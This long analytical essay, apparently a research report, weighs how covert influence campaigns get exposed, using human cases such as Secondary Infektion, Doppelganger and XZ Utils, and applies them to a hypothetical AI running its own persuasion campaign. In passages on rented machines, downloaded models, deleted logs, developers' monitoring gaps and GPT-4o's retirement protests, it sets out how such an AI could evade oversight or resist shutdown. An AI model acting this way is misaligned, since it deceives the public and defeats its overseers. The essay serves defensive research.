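The table cannot show whether long campaigns are more likely to be caught than short ones, because it leaves out every campaign that is still hidden. It does contain some evidence about what led to exposure. If campaigns were caught mainly because their public traces accumulated, investigators should often have started from those traces.

The public traces of these campaigns seldom led to early detection. The Burke Institute's copied articles were public for months before ChatGPT prompts drew attention to them. Editors published the work of Iran's invented journalists for more than a year. In the Dark Clark case, people caught individual lies without finding the campaign. In March 2026 a fact-checking organisation debunked a video that accused Ecuador's government of recruiting its citizens to fight for Ukraine, and in May the Bolivian government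 denied the story about the water supply. OpenAI identified the Russian operation behind both in October. Investigators could then use the old traces to check what the operators had told their superiors.

A campaign's size is not a reliable guide to how long it will last either. Seven invented journalists give a detector 21 pairs to compare, while the thousand Malaysian accounts give it 499,500. The journalists lasted longer, as expected if more pairs make detection easier, but Anthropic found the Malaysian network through its operators' use of Claude, so the number of pairs may have had nothing to do with it. The best support for comparing accounts comes from LKM Company, whose sites were exposed by their matching articles, and from X's suspension of the Tech and Tariffs accounts. But X's suspensions, like Reddit's in the Zurich experiment, apparently did not alert the public to a campaign.

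The use of a monitored model explains more of the record. For ten of the fourteen campaigns in the table, the first known lead came from an AI company that could see the operators' requests. Many operators also made themselves easier to catch. Iranian officials who had hidden their location with foreign phone numbers told Claude their location, institutions and jobs. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write to their superiors, and Linvill thinks this shortcut "helped get them caught".

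That count is inflated, because most of the table comes from reports by those same companies. Operators who avoid their products would rarely appear in it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" whose strategy, according to OpenAI, favours Chinese models its staff can run locally.

The four remaining campaigns were caught in other ways. Meta removed Stoic's accounts and those of the fake Americans, a small investigative group exposed the radio station's operator, and US officials traced IntelEye.

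A longer campaign is probably more likely to be noticed if the developer is monitoring the model, because every request gives the developer another chance to catch it. The same could be true of an AI that ran its own campaign from its developer's servers, if the developer checked what it wrote. But the AI would have no superiors to report to and no reason to mention its plans. If it ran on rented machines instead, investigators would have to find it by the methods that exposed Stoic, the radio station and IntelEye.

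### Whether these campaigns change minds

Even the campaigns with the highest ratings may have persuaded few people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), Renée DiResta accepted that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but she considered it still an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

The figures that companies publish do little to show whether a campaign persuaded anyone. The YouTube channel linked to Stop News recorded about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that the media had cited them. Views can also be fake, as in Malaysia. Dark Clark ranks near the top of the scale because the Polish politician responded to it, but he belonged to the far right and was reacting to an old grievance between Poles and Ukrainians, so the campaign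 probably did not change his mind. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare the opinions of people who saw the material with those of similar people who did not.

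## Correcting for operations that stayed hidden for years

The AI-assisted campaigns with known start dates ran for about four to eighteen months before someone exposed them. Among older operations, one Russian campaign stayed hidden for more than five years and an Indian one for about fourteen, and the CIA kept its ownership of a Swiss company out of the news for almost fifty. These cases show that long concealment is possible, but not how common it is, because people remember them for lasting so long.

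### Years of posts that almost nobody read

Secondary Infektion, an operation run from Russia, published forged letters and invented scandals on blogs and forums. In May 2019 Facebook's security team found a small cluster of its accounts, which other investigators used to look for more. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020), a study for the network analysis company Graphika, traced more than 2,500 items on over 300 platforms, going back to January 2014. The operation had therefore stayed hidden for five years and four months. It is often said to have lasted six years, but that includes the months when it kept posting after Facebook had exposed it.

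The operators typically created an account, posted one article and abandoned the account within an hour. This defeats the standard procedure for comparing accounts, which needs several posts from each. The operators also spread the posts across 300 platforms, which kept any one company from seeing much of the operation. But an account that lasts an hour has no followers, and almost none of the posts drew measurable engagement. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that the operation had "prioritized secrecy over engagement".

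Secondary Infektion may have stayed hidden for five years partly because it published so little. Its 2,500 known items are as many messages as the forty invented residents would send in under a fortnight. If each item had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the operation, the chance of publishing 2,500 unnoticed would be about 8 per cent. At 1 in 3,600, it would be about 50 per cent. The number published before the exposure is uncertain, because some of the 2,500 came afterwards and moderators had probably deleted others.

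Some readers did notice. Commenters mocked the stories or called their authors "Russian trolls", but each was reacting to a single post.

A second set of covert campaigns was much more careless. In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta removed accounts that had been promoting American interests in Central Asia and the Middle East. The companies gave data to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published *Unheard Voice* (2022). *Unheard Voice* found a series of covert campaigns. The oldest covert account it dated began tweeting in October 2017, four years and ten months before publication, but all the accounts aimed at Central Asia dated from June 2020 or later. Meta's share of the covert accounts was 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The average tweet received 0.49 likes.

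Three of the four regional groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which a person would do about one time in sixty. If an account always does so, each post adds ln 60, or about 4.1, to the evidence against it. By the formula for sequential tests, four posts would be enough to raise an alarm at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. A platform would need other evidence too, because newspapers that schedule their posts may show the same pattern. Still, these accounts had shown a strong behavioural pattern for years.

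### Outsiders who knew and kept quiet

Facebook apparently knew about some of the US military's fake accounts two years before the public did. According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, Facebook executives told the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that their staff had easily identified the accounts. The military replied that many of them were for counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. It promised to stop spreading propaganda about COVID, and some of the accounts stayed active.

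The U.S. military's campaign against Chinese vaccines continued until mid-2021. In the Philippines, where few people had yet been vaccinated, Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. A Pentagon audit later found that the main contractor had done too little to hide where the accounts came from.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, is a more extreme case. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it on 12 June 1970, the date given in Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. They rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until it sold the company's assets in 2018. The public learned who had owned Crypto AG only in February 2020, when journalists obtained a classified CIA history of the operation.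 The Daily Herald reprinted the Washington Post's account as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

There had been many reasons to suspect the company. Documents released in the 1970s included incriminating letters between its founder and an American codebreaker, and in 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who didn't know that his machines were rigged. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation), found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service began learning the truth in autumn 1993. The service used what it learned to break the machines' encryption and didn't tell its ministers. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995, but had to stop without establishing who owned it.

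Crypto AG was an espionage operation and did not try to change anyone's opinions, so it is weak evidence of how quickly people notice propaganda but better evidence of what can happen after somebody finds out. Facebook and the Swiss service each identified an operation and left the public uninformed, Facebook for two years and the Swiss service for 26. A company that caught its own AI model running a campaign might also prefer to deal with it privately.

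### Whether a hidden campaign can reach many people

One reply to these cases is that operations stay hidden because hardly anyone notices them, so an AI that needed allies would gain no influence by copying Secondary Infektion. The operation's only real success supports this reply. Shortly before the 2019 British general election, it spread apparently genuine documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States, which became a major story. Graphika's team exposed the effort that November, and Reddit linked the leak to Secondary Infektion in December. Publicity probably helped expose the operation, though by then investigators also knew its habits.

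If operations stay hidden for years because their audiences are small, those with important audiences should come to light sooner. An Indian network found by EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, is hard to reconcile with that prediction. *Indian Chronicles* (Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues, 2020) describes an operation led by an Indian company, the Srivastava Group, that had worked since 2005 to discredit Pakistan and, to a lesser extent, China. It ran more than 750 fake media outlets covering 119 countries and controlled at least ten organisations accredited to the United Nations, most of them defunct bodies that it had revived. One had represented the canned food industry and now mostly sent students to the UN to talk about Pakistan. The former chairman of another, who had died in 2006, apparently attended a UN meeting in 2007.

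The network arranged trips to Kashmir for members of the European Parliament and was tied to the creation of three informal groups inside the parliament. Eleven members wrote or endorsed articles for one of its fake publications in less than six months. ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, then reported such articles as the work of independent media.

EU DisinfoLab published its first findings in October 2019, about fourteen years after the operation began. Its researchers, who had not set out to study South Asia, started from a note by the EU's diplomatic service about EP Today, a magazine that was republishing material from the Russian broadcaster RT. Old website registrations led them from the magazine to the rest of the network. Paulo Casaca, a former member of the European Parliament named in the study, disputed parts of it. EU DisinfoLab amended some details but stood by its findings.

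Machado and colleagues document that the operation gained access to politicians, but they do not measure whether it changed any votes or policies. That access would still be valuable to an AI seeking influential allies. Politicians who accepted a free trip may not have wanted to ask who was paying.

Operators can also buy an audience. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) studied seven news websites linked to the Pentagon's earlier propaganda. They did not seem to rely on fake accounts, and two carried a vague notice about US government funding. One, Entorno Diario, began warning Latin American readers about China in July 2023. Its posts on X drew more than 56 million views, apparently through paid advertising, and the site closed after just over two years. DiResta linked it to a Pentagon contractor in May 2026, based on shared website code and Google's public records of advertisers.

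If nobody publicly identified the sponsor while the site was running, the calculation used for the Zurich experiment would put the chance of exposure below about 1 in 19 million per view. Many users did sense that something was wrong. One asked who was paying to promote a post, and others asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check the claims. But most of the facts were accurate, and in the replies DiResta read, Grok never identified the source of the money.

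The table gives the dates at which outsiders are known to have identified each operation and at which the public learned of it.

| Operation | Start | Known to outsiders by | Made public | Time until public | Reach | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary Infektion | January 2014 | May 2019 | May 2019 | 5 years 4 months | Almost none | Facebook found a cluster of accounts |
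| Pro-Western accounts | October 2017 | Summer 2020 | August 2022 | 4 years 10 months | 0.49 likes per tweet | Twitter and Meta removed accounts and shared data |
| Indian Chronicles | 2005 | October 2019 | October 2019 | About 14 years | European politicians, UN meetings, a major news agency | A chance lead, then website registrations |
| Crypto AG | June 1970 | Autumn 1993 at the latest | February 2020 | Almost 50 years | More than 120 client countries | A leaked CIA history |
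| Entorno Diario | July 2023 | May 2026 | May 2026 | 2 years 10 months | 56 million views, mostly bought | Website code and advertising records |

Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that an operator that stays hidden loses most of its reach if it relies on fake accounts to attract strangers. An operator seems to lose less if it can buy advertisements or speak through an organisation that people already trust.

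### Doppelganger's survival after exposure

An operation may also continue after it is exposed. Doppelganger, which began in 2022, copied the websites of well-known newspapers and filled the copies with pro-Russian articles. Researchers exposed it the same year. In July 2023 the European Union imposed sanctions on seven people and five organisations, including the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that ran the campaign. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that the agency's advertisements on Meta's platforms drew more than 123,000 clicks in the EU after the sanctions. EU DisinfoLab (2024) judged that by May 2024 defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" the operation.

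The operation also continued after the US Justice Department seized its web domains. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files, running to April 2026, that include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites to influence search engines and chatbots. That October, Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) described a new wave aimed at elections in the United States, Israel and France. More than 50 fake people posted on X, and over 1,000 other accounts repeated their posts. Some posts led to three copied news sites that the operators had registered in May 2025 and kept in reserve for 17 months.

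Investigators were still learning basic facts about Doppelganger four years after its first exposure. *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) linked the campaign to officials in Russia's Foreign Ministry and Security Council. DisinfoWatch's *14 Canadians Interviewed for Russia’s Doppelgänger Propaganda Network* (2026) reported that the campaign had used Western academics and politicians, some without their knowledge, to spread its messages.

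But the campaign's survival does not mean it succeeded. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked documents from the agency and concluded that people had overestimated the campaign's impact. Alethea likewise found little authentic engagement with individual posts in the October wave. Pamment and Tsurtsumia also found that the agency had used the measures against it to strengthen its own position.

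Researchers caught Doppelganger within a year, which makes it a success for early detection. It gives less reason to hope that exposure works against an operator that governments can't arrest or switch off, and an AI with copies on rented machines around the world might be such an operator.

Investigators seem to find an operation's later activity much faster than its first. Alethea described the October wave within weeks. EU DisinfoLab discovered the Indian network's new magazine, EU Chronicle, when it was less than six months old, and several teams found new Secondary Infektion stories within a year of Facebook's discovery. Exposing one AI campaign might therefore make similar ones easier to find, unless the next AI studied the case and changed its methods.

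### Why detection looks faster than it is

A list of known operations omits those that are still hidden. It also distorts comparisons over time, because a recent operation can be on the list only if someone found it quickly.

A simple example shows how large this effect can be. Ten operations begin on 1 January every year. Investigators always expose one of the ten after exactly one year, another after two years, and so on until they expose the last after ten. On 2 January 2026, a researcher collects all the known cases. The list includes all ten operations from 2016, which took an average of 5.5 years to expose, but only two from 2024, which took an average of 1.5 years. The researcher might conclude that investigators had become almost four times as fast, even though their speed had not changed.

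Statisticians call this right truncation. A fair comparison would count only operations exposed within two years of starting, for both groups. That leaves two operations from 2016 and two from 2024. Each pair took an average of 1.5 years to be exposed, so the apparent improvement disappears.

The same problem affects the record of AI-assisted campaigns. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so any campaign on the list that relied on it from the start was found within about four years. A campaign that began in January 2023 would come to light in May 2028 if it stayed hidden as long as Secondary Infektion, and in about 2037 if it stayed hidden as long as the Indian network. The eighteen-month maximum among the dated campaigns is therefore no evidence that longer ones don't exist.

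Detection may have improved since the older operations began. Nimmo and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there were many more researchers than in 2016 and platforms were more willing to work with them. But some of those teams have since shrunk, and useful evidence from website registrations has become scarcer. Machado and colleagues relied on registrations from a time when operators took less care to hide their names, and they warned that anonymous registration was making such investigations harder.

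The record also depends on where researchers look. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory noted that research had focused overwhelmingly on authoritarian governments such as those of Russia, China and Iran. Operations by other governments are therefore more likely to be missing from the record. Investigators who start from a list of suspect governments could also overlook an AI acting for itself, or blame its work on one of those governments.

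### Estimating how many remain unseen

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to count animals they can't see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and let them go. Later they catch a second batch and check how many have marks. If few do, the lake must hold many fish they missed the first time.

Investigators could apply this to influence operations. Say that one team finds 40 operations and another, working independently, finds 30, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it has also found 30 per cent of all operations, its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

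40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different operations, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. Because the teams have only 12 operations in common, chance can change this estimate a lot. A standard 95 per cent range for the total runs from about 65 to 129, which would leave 7 to 71 undiscovered.

The calculation also assumes that a find by one team makes a find by the other no more likely. If the first team passes on its leads, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Imagine that the second team found 6 of the 12 shared operations only because of such tips. Without them it would have found 24 operations, with 6 in common, and the estimate would be

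40 × 24 / 6 = 160

The two teams would still have found the same 58 operations between them, but about 102 would remain unseen instead of 42.

Investigators often share leads. Facebook's discovery led other teams to Secondary Infektion, and Twitter and Meta supplied the accounts in *Unheard Voice*. This helps investigators catch more operations, but it makes the overlap between their lists a poor guide to how many they have missed.

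Even teams that never spoke to each other would tend to find the same careless operators, which also makes the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if one team specialises in Russia and the other in Iran, because their lists will overlap very little even if they have found almost everything. It will also be too high if two teams give one operation different names and it is counted twice, as Doppelganger could be, since it is also known as RRN.

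The overlap between the two teams' lists can't account for operations that neither team is able to detect. If both teams relied on AI companies' records of what people ask chatbots to write, a campaign that ran on a downloaded model would appear on neither list. The estimate would stay at 100 whether there were ten such campaigns or a thousand.

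## Looking for persuasion in private channels

Many people already ask chatbots for advice about their work, health and politics, so an AI seeking influence might not need invented residents. It could try to change what its own users believe, email strangers, or advise the staff of a ministry that uses it as an assistant. It could also work through people who don't know who they are working for, like the researchers Dark Clark's operators hired in Latin America.

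All of these channels leave traces, but mostly in private records.

| Channel | Who holds the traces | Who may look | Why methods for account networks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with the AI's own users | The user and usually the developer | The user; the developer's staff, within privacy rules; courts | There are no fake accounts, and one model writes every answer |
| Email | Recipients and mail providers | Recipients; often their employers; police with a warrant | There are no followers, reposts or public posts to compare |
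| Advice inside an organisation | The organisation and sometimes the developer | Managers and auditors; the developer if the contract allows it | A single adviser has no partner accounts |
| People who don't know whom they serve | Those people, their banks and their phone companies | Police with legal powers; journalists, if somebody talks | The people are real and may sincerely agree with each other |

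In the Telegram tests, similar meaning was the best sign that several channels belonged to one campaign. This sign doesn't help with a chatbot's conversations, because the same model writes all of them and should give similar answers to similar questions. Investigators would have to compare the chatbot's answers with those of an honest adviser.

Mail providers scan for spam and malicious links, but a polite message recommending a study contains neither. Each recipient sees only one message, so somebody would have to collect many to notice a pattern.

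Unwitting helpers may be the easiest to investigate, since someone has to pay them and they can talk. But they can reveal only what they know, and Dark Clark's researchers may have known little more than the name of an invented director.

A longer campaign is no more likely to be exposed if the people allowed to look in private channels never do, as in the earlier model where defenders cannot see the campaign at all. In two human cases, private persuasion went on for a long time while the evidence was in plain view or in official files.

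### XZ Utils, 2021–2024

XZ Utils is free compression software that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it for years as a hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan won Collin's trust.

Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement to the project's public mailing list on 29 October 2021, and more followed. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's changes. A "Dennis Ens" joined him the next month. Cox lists seven emails from the pair in two months. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that nobody paid him for the work. The pair kept urging him to hand the project to someone else. On 29 June he wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already", and by 30 December Jia Tan could change the code directly. The Intercept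 (2024) reported that a co-maintainer could do so without anyone else's approval.

Jia Tan then did ordinary maintenance for more than a year. On 23 February 2024 the person or people using that name hid a backdoor in some test files, and published it in a new version the next day. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. By 4 March the debugging tool Valgrind was reporting errors at the backdoor's entry point. Jia Tan gave a misleading explanation for the errors and published a corrected backdoor on 9 March.

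Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, had meanwhile noticed that remote logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. He traced this and the Valgrind errors to the malicious code, as he described in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He alerted the Linux distributor Debian on 28 March and the public the next day.

Jia Tan spent almost 28 months gaining trust before planting the backdoor, and nobody exposed the deception in that time. Freund found the backdoor 34 days later because he was investigating a slowdown it had caused. The friendly patches and impatient emails could never have caused one. An operator who wanted only a say in how Collin ran his project would not have needed a backdoor, so Freund would have had nothing to investigate.

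There were earlier clues. Cox cites the security journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in stolen data. In 2023 a "Hans Jansen" supplied a change that the backdoor later used. He returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the infected version, and Cox found no other sign of him on the internet.

Anyone could have checked these names, but nobody was responsible for doing so, and Collin had too little time even to work on the software. A program that compares accounts would probably have missed them too, since Kumar and Ens appear to have sent only a few emails each.

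Even after the exposure, the records were easy to misread. Colomar (2024) examined the time zones in the project's public history and found that one apparent clue was misleading. Jia Tan's own actions were consistently marked as eight hours ahead of Greenwich, but anyone can change that setting.

### Ana Montes, 1985–2001

Ana Montes spied for Cuba throughout her 16 years as an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a job in which she also advised the US government. She first covered El Salvador and Nicaragua, then switched to covering Cuba in February 1993 and became one of the government's most respected experts on it. The dates below come mainly from the *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), by the US Department of Defense (DoD) Office of Inspector General.

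| Date | Event | Who held the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1985 | Cuban intelligence recruits Montes, then a paralegal at the Justice Department; she joins the DIA | Cuban intelligence |
| 1991 | She admits in a routine review that she misreported part of her past; reviewers have some concern about her honesty but renew her access | DIA security staff |
| About 1994 | She passes a polygraph test | Polygraph examiners |
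| April 1996 | A colleague reports suspicions about her | DIA |
| November 1996 | A DIA agent interviews her and others but cannot substantiate the report | DIA |
| 1998 | Investigators are looking for an unidentified Cuban agent who had travelled to the US base at Guantánamo Bay | FBI and other agencies |
| 2000 | Investigators match the clues to Montes | DIA and FBI |
| September 2001 | The FBI arrests her | FBI |

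The colleague's suspicions concerned February 1996, when Cuba shot down two planes belonging to an exile group. The day before, Montes had arranged for officials to meet a private delegation that had recently visited Cuba. Soon afterwards, a representative of the delegation's organisers told the press that the US government shared the blame. The colleague thought Cuban intelligence had planned this, with Montes's help, to influence American opinion. The DIA agent interviewed Montes almost seven months after the report, and other witnesses confirmed her account of the meeting.

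Two years later, investigators had a description of a Cuban agent but thought the agent most likely worked for the CIA. They looked for evidence of travel to Guantánamo, but the military command that held the passenger records routinely destroyed them after six months. An FBI supervisor later said the Defense Department had been on the list of places to check, but agents had not reached it.

The agencies also shared too little information. The DoD Office of Inspector General blamed indifferent managers, rivalry between agencies and personal rancour. The first DoD liaison officer at the FBI recalled that his department didn't want him to do anything that might get him "kicked out of the room". The inquiry's section on the breakthrough is titled "Serendipity". Once investigators had a name, they worked together well and arrested her about a year later.

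Montes also tried not to say or write anything she could not support with available intelligence, and she searched the classified files only for subjects her job covered. A sceptical reader who checked her sources would have found them genuine. This makes it hard to measure how much she changed the government's beliefs, since an analyst can slant a true account by choosing what to include.

Montes's risk of exposure may have fallen for a time, because each review she passed and each award she won made her seem more trustworthy. An AI adviser could gain trust in the same way after years of good answers. It also wouldn't need to meet handlers or travel secretly to Cuba, as Montes did.

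### What developers can see in their own logs

An AI's developer may have a word-for-word record of everything the adviser told anyone, which the DIA lacked. Suppose 200 parliamentary staff each ask the same assistant five questions about the inspection bill. An honest adviser would mention higher power prices in 40 per cent of its answers, but this one mentions them in 50 per cent. By the formula for sequential tests, each answer adds about 0.02 to the evidence, so someone who could read all 1,000 answers would need about 680 to raise an alarm at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, while someone who saw only five would learn almost nothing.

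Even at a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred, the test needs about 226 answers. If ten organisations each held 100 of the answers and could not share them, none would have enough.

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows what an honest adviser would say. The developer could compare the AI's advice with that of older models or a competitor's model, but those might have the same slant. A real difference might come from biased training material or new facts about power prices, so it would not by itself show that the AI had a plan.

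Privacy limits such searches. People tell chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and their marriages, and would reasonably object if staff read everything to check whether the chatbot was manipulating them. Developers can instead have software scan the chats and pass only a few to staff, or summarise them in groups without names. They may also delete old conversations to protect users, but a developer that kept chats for only thirty days could not compare the first month of a nine-month campaign with the last.

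Some business customers pay for arrangements in which the developer keeps no record of their conversations, or run the model in their own cloud accounts. A bank or ministry may have good reasons for this, but then only its own staff can look for a pattern of persuasion, and they can't see the AI's conversations elsewhere. With a downloaded model, the only logs are those the user chooses to keep, and an AI that controlled its own machines could delete them.

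A developer can also miss things in logs it does have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth case, from January 2026. Staff came across that group in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

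Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Manipulation is much harder to recognise than a web address, because a persuasive answer to an ordinary question may have no feature that a first scan could pick out.

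Automatic monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed for eleven months.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The document behind that commentary, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is one of the most detailed public arguments by a developer that its own models are not secretly dangerous. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous edition. Part of the argument is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic also considers catastrophe less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company, and the monitoring appendix covers internal use. In a persuasion campaign, conversations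 with customers could matter more, because they give a model access to far more people.

METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. Their agreement therefore offers less comfort about stronger models. They had less faith in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggests.

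If they are right, a developer's failure to find a misaligned model is weak evidence that it has none. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not search the logs themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

Outsiders have since gained more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, according to Akinai's *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (2026, in Japanese). This makes someone outside the company more likely to see a worrying pattern, but it doesn't make the public more likely to see the evidence. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about a different risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration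 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors.

### The users who campaigned for GPT-4o

Even complete logs might not settle whether an AI had run a campaign. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired it in February.

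In the first round, GPT-4o's users persuaded its developer to reverse a decision about the model. A campaign that achieved this would arguably reach Category Six on the Breakout Scale, but there is no public evidence that GPT-4o planned anything. The users were sincere and argued openly. Software that looks for coordination might still have flagged them for sharing a hashtag, as it flagged supporters of stricter gun laws in 2018.

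The model's own behaviour may have helped win it defenders, however. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and the company later said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings might have contributed. Such training can favour whatever makes people fond of a model, and people who are fond of it may defend it even if the model has no wish to survive.

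The chats would provide some evidence of whether GPT-4o was trying to stay in service. Helping users who asked for a letter of protest would reveal little, because a model with no aims of its own would also help. It would be more revealing if GPT-4o had often raised its retirement unprompted or urged reluctant users to protest. OpenAI could check this by comparing GPT-4o's chats about its retirement with chats in which users told another model that it was about to be retired.

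## Judging whether exposure would come before success

In August 2025, GPT-4o's users needed only days to get OpenAI to restore the model. If OpenAI had later found in the chats that GPT-4o had recruited them, the discovery would have come after the decision it might have changed. Similarly, a hidden campaign succeeds if it gains enough influence to achieve its goal before an outsider identifies it and somebody can respond.

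### A simple model of the race

Suppose a hidden campaign has a detection rate of 0.05 a month. The cumulative formula, written for continuous time, then gives the chance of exposure within T months as

1 − exp(−0.05 × T)

If campaigns are exposed at a constant rate, after 20 months on average, a 24-month campaign has about a 70 per cent chance of exposure before it ends, and a 3-month campaign about 14 per cent. The 20-month average is an assumption. It is slightly longer than any of the AI-assisted campaigns with known dates lasted, but far shorter than Secondary Infektion's five years.

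The advantage these figures give to shorter campaigns may disappear, because an operator in a hurry usually has to fit the same work into less time. If it sends ten times as many messages a month and each is as risky as before, the detection rate rises tenfold to 0.5 a month. A 2.4-month campaign then has the same 70 per cent chance of exposure as a 24-month one, because it sends the same number of messages.

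A hurried campaign leaves defenders less time to respond. If defenders need three months to confirm the finding, remove the accounts and warn the people targeted, exposure must come at least three months before the campaign would succeed in order to stop it.

| Length of campaign | Detection rate per month | Chance of exposure before the end | Chance of exposure at least three months before the end |
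|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.05 | 70% | 65% |
| 12 months, same number of messages | 0.1 | 70% | 59% |
| 2.4 months, same number of messages | 0.5 | 70% | 0% |
| 3 months, one-eighth of the messages | 0.05 | 14% | 0% |

Defenders would recover most of this loss if they could respond in half a month. They would then have a 61 per cent chance of exposing the 2.4-month campaign in time.

Some causes of exposure, such as a yearly audit or a newly published detection method, are equally likely in any given month however active the campaign is. If such causes accounted for 0.02 of the original monthly rate, and only the other 0.03 rose with activity, the tenfold faster campaign would have a 54 per cent chance of exposure instead of 70 per cent. Speed would then help the operator somewhat, even against defenders who respond at once.

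The model also assumes that the campaign takes a fixed time. Suppose instead that success could come in any month with equal probability, after an average of 24 months. The chance that exposure comes first is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 1/24) = 55 per cent

The chance that exposure comes before success is lower than 70 per cent because a lucky campaign may succeed early. The odds depend only on the ratio between the rates of exposure and success, so an advance in AI that doubled both rates would not change the odds.

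### How long AI can work alone

METR measures how autonomous AI systems are by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an AI is expected to succeed half the time. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models' research abilities as increasingly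 hard to measure.

Someone who worked full-time on a nine-month campaign would put in about 1,500 hours. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 24 hours, or three working days. The horizon would have to double six times to reach 1,500 hours, which would take two years at one doubling every four months.

That calculation is a poor forecast for influence campaigns because METR's tasks mostly involve software. Even for software, the horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 24 hours could therefore mean a true horizon anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours.

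Models do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models have improved at this over the past year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it for the newest ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

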